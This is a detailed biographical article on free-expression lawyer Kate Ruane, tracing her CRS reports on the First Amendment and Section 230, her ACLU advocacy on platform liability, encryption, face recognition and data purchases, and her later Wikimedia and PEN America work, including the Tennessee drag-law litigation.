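# Kate Ruane: career, writings and testimony on free expression law

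## Legal training and eleven years advising Congress

Kate Ruane is an American lawyer who works on free speech and technology policy. She directs the Free Expression Project at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington. Before she became an advocate she spent eleven years as a nonpartisan legal analyst for Congress. Her posts, in order:

- Congressional Research Service (CRS), legislative attorney, about 2007 to 2018
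- American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), senior legislative counsel, from about 2018 until at least June 2021
- Wikimedia Foundation, lead public policy specialist for the United States, until the end of 2022
- PEN America, director of US free expression programs, from January 2023
- CDT, director of the Free Expression Project, since late 2023

Ruane comes from Scranton, Pennsylvania, according to PEN America's announcement of her appointment there. She received a B.A. from the University of Pennsylvania in 2002 and a J.D. from American University Washington College of Law in May 2007. According to the ACLU, she was an expert on the free speech clause of the First Amendment at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and also covered telecommunications and consumer privacy. Neither organisation gives dates for her eleven years at CRS, but she signed a CRS paper in February 2018, almost eleven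 years after she received her law degree.

### What a lawyer at CRS does

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is a department of the Library of Congress that works only for Congress. It began in 1914 as a reference desk and for decades mostly supplied facts and passed on other people's research. A 1970 law gave it its present name and directed it to do more analysis of its own. While Ruane worked there, it had a staff of about 675, including lawyers, economists, librarians and scientists (Congressional Research Service, 2011). Only members of Congress and their staffs can place requests, and CRS may respond with a report, a memorandum, a briefing or a telephone call.

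CRS makes no policy recommendations, so its lawyers do not tell members how to vote. The U.S. Code requires the service to help committees judge, "without partisan bias", whether a proposal is advisable and what its results would probably be. The service stays neutral because members of both parties use the same analysts and need advice from people with no interest in the outcome. CRS also helps Congress stay independent of the executive branch, which had more than 2.75 million employees in 2011. A legislature that relied on the executive branch for information would struggle to oversee it.

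A CRS lawyer reviewing a speech bill explains the existing law, estimates how a court would rule and records what supporters and critics argue, but doesn't say whether the bill is a good idea. This neutrality is limited, because a warning that the courts would probably strike a bill down can do the bill a good deal of damage.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) also lists confidentiality among its core values, and its staff may not discuss their work for one congressional office with another office or with outsiders. What Ruane told individual members is therefore not on the public record. For most of her time there, CRS did not publish its reports either, but members could release them and private websites collected them. Congress did not order their publication online until March 2018, after two decades of failed attempts (Amiot 2018, *Congressional Research Service Products*). Three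 documents that she wrote as Kathleen Ann Ruane are most relevant to her later career.

### The First Amendment and its exceptions

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging freedom of speech. Its text mentions only Congress. In *Freedom of Speech and the Press*, the law professors Stone and Volokh explain that the Supreme Court applies it to every level and branch of government, but that it does not protect speakers against private employers, colleges or landowners. A social media company is also private, so it does not violate the First Amendment when it deletes a post, though a law ordering the deletion might.

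*Freedom of Speech and Press* (Ruane, 2014) explained to Congress what speech the government may restrict despite the First Amendment. Ruane took over the report from Henry Cohen, a CRS colleague who signed the 2009 edition, so its structure and some of its wording may be his. The report addresses whether the courts would uphold a bill about speech, a question any member proposing one has to ask.

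The analysis begins with the few categories of speech that government may ban outright. One is obscenity, which is much narrower than pornography. A work is obscene only if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The list also includes child pornography, whether or not it is obscene, "fighting words" (insults likely to provoke an immediate breach of the peace), true threats, and incitement to imminent lawless action. Ruane told Congress not to expect the list to grow. In a 2010 case about depictions of animal cruelty, the Supreme Court had declined to add to it but left open the possibility of future additions.

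The First Amendment protects all other speech, but to varying degrees. A law that restricts speech for its content generally has to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires the law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Rules about the time, place or manner of speech face an easier test if they ignore content. They must be narrowly tailored to serve a significant interest and leave the speaker ample other channels. Advertising, broadcasting, defamation, speech harmful to children and the speech of public employees receive less than full protection, under tests of their own. Choosing the right test is a large part of the job, as *Freedom of Speech* (Killion, 2024), a newer CRS overview, shows.

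One of Ruane's examples shows that whether a ban is constitutional can depend on the reason for it. In 1996 Congress outlawed images that appeared to show minors in sexual conduct, even if no child had taken part. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in 2002. The Court reasoned that government may ban pornography made with real children because making it harms them, but that the 1996 law targeted the content of the images. It also said that government may not prohibit speech merely because it raises the chance of a crime at some indefinite future time. Congress responded with a redrafted ban in 2003.

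Parts of the report are now out of date. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court added a requirement that prosecutors in true-threats cases show the speaker was at least reckless about how the words would come across. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites verify users' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny, although its earlier internet cases had pointed to strict scrutiny.

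### Section 230 and a defamatory post

The First Amendment limits what government can do to a speaker, but it does not settle who is liable when one private person's words injure another. American law long treated publishers and distributors differently. *Overview of Section 230* (2020), from the think tank ITIF, explains that a book's publisher is responsible for illegal content in it, while the bookseller generally is not. Online services fitted neither category well. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher, partly because it moderated its message boards. As a result, a company that tried to clean up its site took on more legal risk than one that did nothing.

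Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which contains two protections. One bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. The other covers good-faith decisions to remove material the service finds objectionable. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* (2019) summarizes them as shielding a company both for transmitting users' content and for taking it down. Courts have used the first protection to dismiss claims including defamation, negligence and housing discrimination, according to the agency's *Section 230* (2024).

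In *How Broad A Shield?* (2018), a short Congressional Research Service paper for members of Congress, Ruane explained how judges apply that bar. A defendant must show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim rests on information from someone else, and that the claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

If a user of a review site falsely writes that a named builder took deposits from customers and vanished, the builder can sue the user. He would almost certainly lose a suit against the site, because the site is an interactive computer service, the user supplied the accusation, and a defamation claim over it would treat the site as its publisher.

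If one of the site's employees wrote the review as part of the job, Section 230 would not protect the site, because the accusation would no longer come from someone else. The builder could sue the site as he could sue a newspaper. He would still have to prove his case, and the First Amendment would still limit what counts as actionable defamation.

The harder disputes lie between those versions. Courts ask whether the site materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Ruane wrote that a site keeps its protection when it corrects a user's grammar or offers neutral tools for writing posts. It loses that protection if it solicits unlawful content and actively helps to develop it. If the site deletes the review, the reviewer has no First Amendment claim against it because it is a private company, and Section 230 will usually defeat other suits over the removal.

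### Advocacy of terrorism online

Ruane's September 2016 report for the Congressional Research Service, *The Advocacy of Terrorism on the Internet*, drew on both bodies of law. Islamic State was recruiting and claiming attacks on social media, and one study estimated that it controlled more than 30,000 Twitter accounts in 2014. Press reports linked the San Bernardino and Boston Marathon attackers to the online sermons of Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen who had been killed in an American drone strike. Some members of Congress wanted to know whether the government could ban online speech advocating terrorism.

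Ruane answered that a general ban would likely be unconstitutional. She started from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. Under that decision, government may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it. Most propaganda that praises terrorism in the abstract does not meet that test. She conceded that nobody knows exactly how soon "imminent" is. The Supreme Court protected an anti-war protester who shouted about taking the street "later". But a California appeals court found incitement when someone offered money for killing or injuring American Nazis five weeks before a march.

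Ruane doubted both arguments that supporters of a ban made for avoiding *Brandenburg*. Some compared terrorist propaganda to child pornography. She thought the comparison probably failed, because producing propaganda does not necessarily injure anyone, and the Court had already refused to accept the remaining "indefinite future" risk as grounds for a ban. Others argued that the internet spreads such speech so easily that the government should have more room to regulate it, as it does with broadcasting. The Supreme Court had refused to treat the internet like broadcasting in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), a case about indecent material and minors, and Ruane saw no sign in existing law that terrorism would change the result.

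Congress did have another tool, a federal law that makes it a crime to give "material support" to a designated foreign terrorist organisation. That support can include speech, such as training or expert advice. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld the law even against people who wanted to teach such groups how to apply for humanitarian aid and negotiate peace. The Court stressed that the law covered only speech coordinated with a group, not independent advocacy. It is much less clear where coordination begins. Ruane pointed to Tarek Mehanna, who translated Al Qaeda material and had travelled to Yemen in search of a training camp. A federal appeals court upheld his convictions in 2013 and said the government did not have to prove a direct link to the group, though it did not hold that the translations alone would have been enough.

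It was also unclear whether a platform such as Twitter could commit the crime by letting Islamic State open an account. Prosecutors would have to show coordination and prove that the company knew whom it was serving. Ruane found no case in which the Justice Department had attempted such a prosecution, and she left the question open. She noted that a company's efforts to remove terrorist accounts might serve as evidence that it knew terrorists were using its service. Prodigy had faced much the same problem in 1995, when moderating content worsened its legal position.

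Section 230 was an obstacle to private lawsuits because it blocks many civil claims, though not federal prosecutions. In *Fields v. Twitter*, relatives of American contractors killed in an attack in Jordan argued that they were suing Twitter for providing accounts to Islamic State, not for anything the group had posted. The trial court dismissed the case in 2016, holding that deciding who may have an account is a publisher's decision. It also held that even private messages count as published, since in defamation law communicating a statement to one other person is enough. Ruane expected other courts to read Section 230 as broadly.

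The families kept losing, but largely on other grounds. An appeals court upheld the *Fields* dismissal in 2018 because the link between Twitter's conduct and the killings was too weak. Weeks after Ruane's report, Congress had widened the terrorism statute to allow suits against those who aid and abet an attack. The Supreme Court held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that running a service open to everyone and failing to remove Islamic State's accounts did not amount to aiding and abetting. It did not rule on Section 230, and a later overview from the Congressional Research Service confirms that the Court's one case on the provision resolved nothing about it.

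Ruane's reading of *Brandenburg* has held up better. A 2019 successor, the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism, Violent Extremism, and the Internet*, also treated abstract advocacy of violence as protected. It cautioned that the material support cases offer little guidance on a law aimed at online speech alone, because prosecutors in those cases had generally shown some further step in coordination with a terrorist group.

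### The 2018 paper and the sex trafficking bills

Ruane wrote *How Broad A Shield?* because Congress was about to decide whether to narrow Section 230 for the first time in years. Critics blamed the provision for letting websites run sex trafficking advertisements without fear of liability. Ruane pointed out that Section 230 had never blocked federal criminal prosecutions, including those under the federal sex trafficking statute. The dispute was over civil suits and state prosecutions. Her 2016 report had already noted an appeals court ruling that Section 230 could bar even civil suits based on violations of federal criminal law.

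Two pending bills, one in each chamber, would have removed the shield in many such cases. The Congressional Research Service paper also described critics' fears that the bills would have unintended consequences for free expression online. One of these critics was Chris Cox, a former congressman and a sponsor of Section 230, who proposed that Congress pass a resolution restating that the provision was never meant to protect criminal behaviour. Ruane reported these positions without endorsing any of them.

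Her list of exceptions was out of date within two months because the House bill became law in April 2018. The law allowed some civil claims and state prosecutions against online services over sex trafficking. When the next major proposal to narrow Section 230 came up in 2020, Ruane was at the ACLU and free to oppose it under her own name.

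## Online speech and privacy at the ACLU

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is a nonprofit that defends civil liberties in court and lobbies for them in Congress and the states. Ruane worked on surveillance, consumer privacy and free speech in its National Political Advocacy Department, according to her Just Security biography. She could now recommend how members of Congress should vote, which CRS lawyers cannot do.

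Several of Ruane's early articles opposed bills against boycotts of Israel. The ACLU published one of them, "Marco Rubio and His Colleagues Need a Refresher on the First Amendment", in January 2019.

As a senior legislative counsel, Ruane was in effect a lobbyist. She signed letters that explained a bill and asked members of Congress to support or oppose it, took questions from their offices, commented to reporters and wrote articles for the public. In one letter, the ACLU warned senators that it would "score" their vote, meaning it would count the vote in its record of how each member treats civil liberties. She seems not to have testified before Congress for the ACLU, since its biographies of her mention no testimony.

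The dates of her time at the ACLU are approximate. Her earliest signed article on its website is from 10 December 2018 and her last is from 17 June 2021. She still held the post on 21 April 2021, when she signed a letter to Congress. The website now lists her as a "former" counsel even on an article from February 2021, so the label does not show when she left. A later biography lists three years as "Senior Advisor for the First Amendment and Consumer Privacy", but she signed her letters as senior legislative counsel. Three years is plausible if she joined soon after her last CRS paper in February 2018, or stayed until late 2021.

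### Trump's order on social media

In May 2020 Twitter put fact-checking labels on President Trump's tweets for the first time, over false claims about voting by mail. Trump responded on 28 May with an executive order directing the Commerce Department to ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for a rule narrowing Section 230. The order also threatened to withhold government advertising from platforms over their decisions about content.

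Trump complained that the platforms silenced conservatives. The order opened with a broader concern, that a handful of companies controlled a central forum for public debate. Ruane shared that concern but rejected the rest in an ACLU article the next day. She argued that a fact-checking label is the platform's own speech, so punishing Twitter for one is retaliation, which the Constitution forbids. Even an empty threat, she argued, is harmful if it makes companies more cautious about contradicting a president. She put it more bluntly in her official ACLU (2020) comment: "The First Amendment protects us from the government, not the government from us."

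She also argued that neither the president nor the FCC could rewrite a statute, and that the order would hurt Trump himself, because platforms would not risk hosting his tweets without Section 230. She overstated her case when she wrote that no website owner would allow public posts without the provision, since online services had run message boards before it became law in 1996. By October she wrote only that owners would be "far more reluctant", which is easier to defend.

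CDT, Ruane's later employer, sued within days. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech-rights group sues Trump to stop social-media order* (2020) reported that CDT, too, argued that the order punished Twitter for exercising its rights. The FCC never adopted the rule, and President Biden revoked the order in May 2021.

### The EARN IT Act and other Section 230 bills

Congress, unlike the president, can amend Section 230, and a bill to do so was already before the Senate. Senator Lindsey Graham had introduced the EARN IT Act in March 2020 to fight child sexual abuse online. Platforms had to report abuse material they knew of but did not have to look for it, so a company that never searched had little to report. Because of Section 230, victims could rarely sue a platform where their images circulated. The sponsors said their bill would hold powerful companies accountable for failing to protect children.

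The bill would have created a commission, led by the attorney general, to write best practices for preventing and reporting child sexual exploitation. Congress would then have voted on them under a fast-track procedure. A platform that certified compliance would have kept its Section 230 protection for abuse material posted by users, though a false certification could bring criminal penalties. A platform that did not certify would have lost that protection unless a judge found its own practices reasonable. The bill would also have lowered the standard of fault, letting claimants win by proving that a platform was reckless rather than that it knew of the material.

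Ruane and three colleagues urged senators to vote no in a letter for the ACLU (2020), and she published an ACLU article the next day. Their main concern was end-to-end encryption, which prevents platforms from scanning messages because only the sender and recipient can read them. Attorney General William Barr had named encryption as a leading obstacle to investigations. The ACLU lawyers expected a commission under Barr to recommend that companies avoid encryption or build in "back doors" for police, which criminals and foreign governments could also use. A company that kept its encryption might face lawsuits claiming that doing so was itself reckless. The lawyers listed that summer's racial justice protesters, victims of domestic violence and American soldiers in the Middle East among the people who relied on encrypted messages.

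These were predictions about a commission that did not yet exist. For their second objection, that platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid lawsuits, the lawyers pointed to the 2018 sex trafficking law. Ruane wrote that after it passed, whole websites where sex workers had shared safety information disappeared, and file storage services began deleting lawful sexual content. She expected the new bill to lead platforms to remove sex education and support groups for transgender teenagers as well. The letter cited mostly press reports as evidence of these effects, and the ACLU was backing a bill for a federal study to measure them.

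The letter's third argument was that the bill could help abusers go free. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and its agents, so it does not apply to a company that scans its own service by choice. But if the government writes the scanning rules and penalises companies that ignore them, a court might treat a company that scans under those rules as a government agent and throw out evidence it found without a warrant. A federal appeals court had already applied this reasoning in 2016 to the national clearinghouse that receives abuse reports, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice.

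Supporters of the bill replied that users who accept terms of service allowing searches give up their expectation of privacy, and that courts might accept automated scanning as they accept drunk-driving checkpoints and sniffer dogs. The ACLU lawyers answered that the Supreme Court does not let contract terms automatically settle Fourth Amendment rights, and that it had barred police from bringing a dog onto a suspect's porch without a warrant. They argued that some searches, though not all, would fail in court, and that the bill put the prosecutions that relied on them at risk for no good reason.

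The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an amended version on 2 July 2020. Under the amendments, the best practices became voluntary and offering encryption would not by itself make a company liable. This partly met the ACLU's first objection, but the new version also opened platforms to claims under state law. The full Senate never voted on it. When the bill returned in 2022, the free expression group ARTICLE 19 (2022) warned that providers would face dozens of state laws with different standards of fault. The ACLU was still opposing another version in May 2023 (Pearlman 2023), and neither later version became law.

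By October 2020, Congress was considering many Section 230 proposals, and Ruane argued in another ACLU article that their supporters wanted incompatible things. Many Republicans thought platforms removed too much conservative speech. Many Democrats worried about the removal of posts by minorities, and other critics wanted platforms to do more about disinformation and hate speech. She thought changing the liability rules would solve none of these problems, because companies would remove more posts if they could be sued over them and add fewer fact checks if doing so risked a lawsuit.

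Her example of the second problem was the Online Content Policy Modernization Act, which would have increased the legal risk for platforms that "editorialize" on users' posts. A platform might then have been less willing to add a label like the one that had angered Trump. Fifteen organisations and individuals had already opposed the bill in a letter published by the R Street Institute (2020), a think tank. They complained that the sponsors had introduced it only days before a scheduled committee vote. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

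Ruane answered the charge that Section 230 puts technology companies above the law by pointing out that it does not cover their own conduct. Illinois residents had been able to sue Facebook for using face recognition on them without their consent, and the ACLU had filed discrimination charges over job advertisements that Facebook showed only to younger men. She preferred to hold companies accountable through privacy law and by pressing them to explain their content moderation and let users challenge it. Congress is still interested in the EARN IT approach. Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* describes a current bill on deepfakes that would again make Section 230 protection depend on a "reasonable process".

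### The suspension of Donald Trump

Two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter banned him permanently. Facebook had already suspended him indefinitely. Ruane issued a statement for the ACLU the same day as Twitter's ban, and it became her most widely reported comment at the organization. The full text is in *ACLU Counsel Warns of 'Unchecked Power' of Twitter, Facebook After Trump Suspension*, VoterVoice's copy of a Newsweek report.

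The headline covers only half of what she said. She began by accusing Trump of using social media to undermine the will of voters and said, "We understand the desire to permanently suspend him now". She then said everyone should be concerned when companies have unchecked power to remove people from platforms that billions rely on. Trump could still turn to his press team or Fox News, she said, but many Black, Brown and LGBTQ activists whom the companies had censored could not. She did not call the ban illegal or ask Twitter to reverse it. She asked the companies to apply their rules "transparently" to everyone, which The Washington Times (2021) paraphrased as "equally".

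Liberal Currents' *Trump Versus Twitter* called the ACLU's concern misplaced and pointed out that Twitter had not violated Trump's right to free speech, but Ruane had never claimed that it had. Arisha Hatch of the civil rights group Color of Change welcomed the ban as long overdue but shared Ruane's concern about less powerful users, according to Good Morning America.

The better argument against her was about safety. Five people had died, and when Twitter briefly let Trump back on, he praised his supporters and said he would skip the inauguration. Twitter said people were already planning armed protests, including a second attack on the Capitol and attacks on state capitols on 17 January. A company in that position cannot wait for proof that the next post will cause violence. No second attack came, but Washington was under heavy military guard by then, so it is hard to say how much the ban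 helped.

In May 2021 Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company had set up to review difficult content decisions, upheld the suspension but not its indefinite length, because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty. It gave the company six months to choose a proper one. Ruane, Eidelman and Granick, writing for the ACLU, largely agreed. They thought Facebook should remove individual posts that broke its rules and avoid a lifetime ban. They also found Facebook's rule against praising "dangerous individuals and organizations" far too vague. On 6 January Facebook had banned calls for peaceful protests that would break Washington's curfew, and the three feared it could use the rule on organised crime in the same way against racial justice protesters elsewhere.

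They had doubts about the board too. Facebook had refused to answer some of its questions, including how the news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. Users whose accounts Facebook had suspended could not appeal to the board, so the ruling did little to help the people Ruane had worried about in January.

Facebook settled on a two-year suspension in June. By then Florida had passed a law that barred platforms from removing candidates for office. Eidelman and Ruane (2021) argued in *The Problem With Censoring Political Speech Online* that the law was plainly unconstitutional. They relied on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down an earlier Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. They reasoned that if the state cannot make a newspaper carry a politician's words, it cannot make Twitter carry them either.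 The ACLU made the same argument in a friend-of-the-court (amicus) brief.

Ruane held that Twitter had a constitutional right to ban Trump but should use that right sparingly. These positions are consistent, just as someone can defend a newspaper's right to publish an editorial and still disagree with it. She and Eidelman asked more of Facebook, Google and Twitter than of small sites because a ban from a large platform cuts a speaker off from far more people.

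The position is weaker on remedies. In May, Ruane and her co-authors had written that Facebook had "quasi-monopoly power" and presented itself as a platform for free speech rather than an edited newspaper. Florida's supporters could cite both points and ask why the newspaper precedent should apply. *Tornillo* answers the first point well, because the Court heard much the same complaint about concentrated ownership of the press and still ruled for the newspaper. But the ruling leaves users with little beyond persuasion if a dominant company ignores its critics.

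Their case for leaving politicians' posts up is also uneven. They argued that voters need to know what candidates think, and that courts had used Trump's tweets as evidence in challenges to his ban on transgender troops and his travel ban. An archive would preserve that evidence just as well, and they recommended one for any posts platforms removed. The argument about voters is a stronger reason to keep the accounts open. But Madihha Ahussain of Muslim Advocates told Tech Policy Press that even the possibility of Trump's return to Facebook was dangerous.

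Twitter restored Trump's account in November 2022, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced in January 2023 that it would do the same. The ACLU's director (2023) called Meta's decision "the right call". A federal judge blocked the Florida law in June 2021. The Supreme Court sent the case back for further analysis in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but the majority relied on *Tornillo* and treated a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed as protected expression.

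### Government purchases of personal data

Ruane's article of 21 April 2021, "Privacy Rights Do Not Come With a Price Tag", is about government agencies that buy personal data. She explained that weather apps, dating apps and others collect users' locations and sell them to data brokers. The Internal Revenue Service and the Department of Homeland Security had bought some of this data and used it to track people without a warrant. The military had bought location data collected by apps for Muslims, including a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

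The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 also restricts what phone and internet companies may hand over, but it does not cover data brokers, who have no direct relationship with the people they track. An agency that would need a warrant to get a customer's movements from Verizon could therefore buy similar information from a broker without one.

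Agencies had an argument for doing so, since the 2018 case concerned data that the government had compelled a company to produce, while brokers sell to any willing customer. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in early 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for purchases. Ruane thought warrantless purchases defeated the purpose of the Fourth Amendment, but she conceded that the courts might never settle the question. She wanted Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have banned such purchases. The bill would also have extended privacy law to the owners of data cables and cell towers, and ended the attorney general's power to give companies civil immunity for helping with surveillance that no statute requires or permits.

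The Senate bill had 21 cosponsors from both parties but never left committee, according to ProPublica's *S.1265*. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a later version, and the full House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not. The government has continued to buy data, and in 2026 the ACLU and CDT warned in a joint amicus brief that AI lets it learn far more from what it buys.

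### Face recognition

Face recognition software searches a database of photographs for a match to an image of a face. In February 2021 Ruane called on President Biden to halt its use by federal agencies and to stop states and cities from buying it with federal money. More than 35 organisations and individuals signed a letter making the same request.

Part of her case was about accuracy. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and daughters after a false match, and he spent 30 hours in jail. When the ACLU tested Amazon's software, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a lower confidence setting than it recommends for police work. Ruane also cited research led by Joy Buolamwini at MIT, in which commercial systems got the person's sex wrong for up to a third of Black women's faces. Judging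 sex is a different task from finding a match in a database.

But she did not want Congress or the president to wait for better software. She told the press that the technology was a threat "when it works, and when it doesn't", in the words of an ACLU release. A perfectly accurate system connected to street cameras could record everyone who goes to a protest, a church or an abortion clinic, and better accuracy would make such tracking easier. This argument is more durable than her other one because it doesn't depend on error rates, which may fall.

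Police and other supporters wanted to use facial recognition software to find fugitives and investigate crimes. According to The Nation Thailand's *Civil rights groups ask Biden administration to oppose facial recognition software*, they argued that people already used the same technology to unlock their phones. But phone owners choose to use it, unlike passers-by filmed by a street camera. The argument about solving crimes is harder to dismiss, and a complete moratorium would end the software's benefits to investigators along with its abuses.

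Ruane returned to the subject in June in *Grassroots Activists are Leading the Fight to Stop Face Recognition* (Ruane, 2021), the last article she signed for the ACLU. She wrote that local campaigns had won bans on government use of the technology in 20 cities and counties, and that Vermont and Virginia had acted at state level. This success had created a new danger, she explained, because police and technology companies were lobbying for weaker federal and state laws that would preempt, or override, stricter local ones. She supported a bill in Congress that would instead have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and cut off federal support for state and local purchases.

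That bill did not pass, and Biden did not impose the moratorium. In 2022 Virginia replaced its ban with a law that lets police use face recognition under set conditions.

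## The Wikimedia Foundation and PEN America

Ruane was the lead public policy specialist for the United States at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, and represented the encyclopedia in Washington. Volunteers, rather than the foundation, write the articles and settle most disputes about what belongs in them. The site has 58 million articles and more than 16 billion visits a month, according to Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Worries Its Volunteer Editors Could Be Liable to Lawsuits*. It is far too large for the foundation's lawyers to check before publication.

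Section 230 makes this arrangement possible, because people who object to an article generally cannot sue the foundation over what a volunteer wrote. In September 2021 a Florida court dismissed defamation claims against the foundation on that ground, as Techdirt's *If You Want To Know Why Section 230 Matters, Just Ask Wikimedia* (2021) recounts. Editors are still liable for what they write themselves, but Section 230 also covers users of online services, so it can protect an editor who passes on someone else's words. Foundation lawyers worried that, without it, even linking to another page could expose volunteers to lawsuits.

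In 2024, the Wikimedia Foundation received 664 requests to change or remove content, excluding copyright complaints, and granted four, according to Mullin's interview for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, *The Internet Still Works*. Jacob Rogers, a Wikimedia Foundation lawyer, told Mullin that articles about living people are a particular risk. He said looser liability rules might make editors too careful to write important public information.

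Ruane therefore had a new reason to oppose the EARN IT Act, which she had fought at the ACLU. When the bill returned in 2022, she led the foundation's opposition, and the foundation joined more than 60 other organisations in an open letter that CDT published. Wikimedia Foundation's *Don't Blink* (2023), which includes a farewell to Ruane, records that the letter entered the Congressional Record. She also wrote to lawmakers against the SMART Copyright Act, which could have forced Wikipedia to use particular technical tools to monitor copyright infringement. Section 230 would not have helped, since it does not cover copyright claims.

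After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ruane and the digital rights group Access Now led a campaign to keep Russians connected to the internet despite sanctions. The American and British governments then authorised companies to continue providing essential internet services in Russia. The Wikimedia Foundation gave Ruane much of the credit, but her influence is hard to judge because both governments had their own reasons to want Russians to see independent news. She also began the foundation's campaign to reform Section 702, a surveillance law that lets the National Security Agency collect foreigners' communications, including their messages with Americans, without individual warrants.

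### The post at PEN America

PEN America is a literary organisation that defends writers and free expression. Ruane became its first Sy Syms Director of US Free Expression Programs on 9 January 2023. The Sy Syms Foundation had endowed the post with $1 million.

PEN America announced that Ruane would lead its advocacy, campaigning and litigation on the First Amendment and guide its lobbying in the states. The subjects it listed were disinformation, press freedom, the future of journalism and local news, protest rights and a wider culture of free expression. She also stressed disinformation and local news in her statement.

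Three of the four activities listed in a later biography, the Family Online Safety Institute's *Kate Ruane*, concern drag shows, school libraries and classroom teaching, none of which the announcement mentioned. The change was probably due largely to state legislatures. In 2023 alone, they considered about 26 bills like Tennessee's restrictions on drag, according to the First Amendment Coalition's *Judge strikes down Tennessee anti-drag show law* (2023). Ruane led PEN America's advocacy against such bills.

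### Tennessee's drag law

Tennessee's Adult Entertainment Act of 2023 made it a crime to perform "adult cabaret entertainment" on public property or anywhere a minor could see it. A first offence was a misdemeanour and any later one a felony. Under the definition Judge Nalbandian (2024) set out in *Friends of George's, Inc. v. Mulroy*, the show must feature strippers, exotic dancers, "male or female impersonators" or similar entertainers, and it must also be "harmful to minors". This last requirement applies the obscenity test to sexual or violent material with minors as the audience. The show must therefore lack serious value for minors, so a man in a dress who reads children an ordinary story does not break the law.

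The bill's Senate sponsor, Jack Johnson, argued that it closed a gap. Tennessee already required businesses that mainly offered adult entertainment to keep children out, but the rule did not cover a restaurant that put on an occasional show. The bill still let adults watch such performances in venues that excluded minors. Johnson said he had received hundreds of calls and emails from outraged parents, and a supporter in the House described a show advertised as "family-friendly" whose performers had previously stripped and simulated sex. The House sponsor had called a drag show in Jackson "child abuse" but admitted he did not know what was in it, according to *Drag Story Time*, a law review article.

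Opponents asked why the law mentioned impersonators at all, since a legislature worried about sexual shows could keep children away from them regardless of who performed. David Taylor, who employed drag performers at his Nashville venues, told lawmakers that the state regulates strippers for their behaviour, whereas drag depends only on a choice of clothing. If the law singles out a kind of expression, it has to pass strict scrutiny. Opponents also called the law vague, because a bawdy joke might be harmless to a teenager but unsuitable for a five-year-old, and performers could not tell which age a prosecutor would use as the standard.

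Friends of George's, a drag theatre company in Memphis, sued, and in June 2023 federal judge Thomas Parker ruled the law unconstitutional. He noted that lawmakers had used the word "drag" 29 times in one transcript, but it appears nowhere in the act, according to WPLN's *Tennessee's law restricting drag has been ruled unconstitutional*. His injunction covered only Shelby County, which includes Memphis. The state attorney general called the law narrowly tailored to protect minors and said it remained in force elsewhere, as Axios' *Federal judge blocks "unconstitutional" Tennessee drag law* (2023) reported.

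Ryan Desmond, a prosecutor in Blount County, at the other end of the state, acted on that view. On 29 August 2023, four days before a Pride festival was due to open, he wrote to its organisers that he intended to enforce the law. In PEN America's *Threat by Tennessee Prosecutor to Enforce Drag Performance Ban at Pride Festival*, Ruane called this "a brazen attempt to chill the speech" of LGBTQ people and their allies, and placed it in a tradition that included police raids on gay bars. Another federal judge, Ronnie Greer, issued a temporary restraining order that Friday, and the festival took place the next day, according to JURIST's *US federal judge sides with Tennessee Pride festival* (2023).

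She had a good point about the letter, since a threat just before an event can silence lawful performers even if the prosecutor never charges anyone. But the press release carelessly suggested that the act might cover plays with cross-dressing roles, or transgender people in their ordinary clothes, without mentioning that a performance also had to be harmful to minors.

That requirement decided the Memphis case on appeal. In July 2024 a federal appeals court reversed Parker's ruling by two votes to one, holding that Friends of George's had no standing to sue. Tennessee's highest court had read "harmful to minors" to cover only material without serious value for a reasonable 17-year-old, and the company's witness had testified that its shows were suitable for a 15-year-old. Judge Nalbandian concluded that the company was not planning to do anything the law arguably prohibited. To challenge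 the law, performers must therefore argue that their own work may lack serious value for a 17-year-old.

Judge Andre Mathis wrote in dissent that the Tennessee court had been interpreting a different statute, about displaying material for sale. He added that the company had already changed its shows and spent more on security out of fear of prosecution. He considered the ban on performing where minors might watch a content-based restriction and would have struck it down. The majority's narrow reading protects most drag, but performers cannot fully rely on it because state courts do not have to follow a federal court's interpretation of Tennessee law.

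The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. Blount Pride, the festival's organiser, seemed better placed in its separate suit because it had received the kind of warning letter that Friends of George's lacked. Desmond's lawyers answered that he had made no threats about future performances, according to WPLN's *Tennessee drag ban to stay as SCOTUS refuses to hear the case*. Greer dismissed this suit too in October 2025, again largely for lack of standing. The organisers appealed, and the appeal was still under way when Hoodline's *ACLU Fights to Revive Blount Pride Free Speech Showdown in Sixth Circuit* appeared in February 2026.

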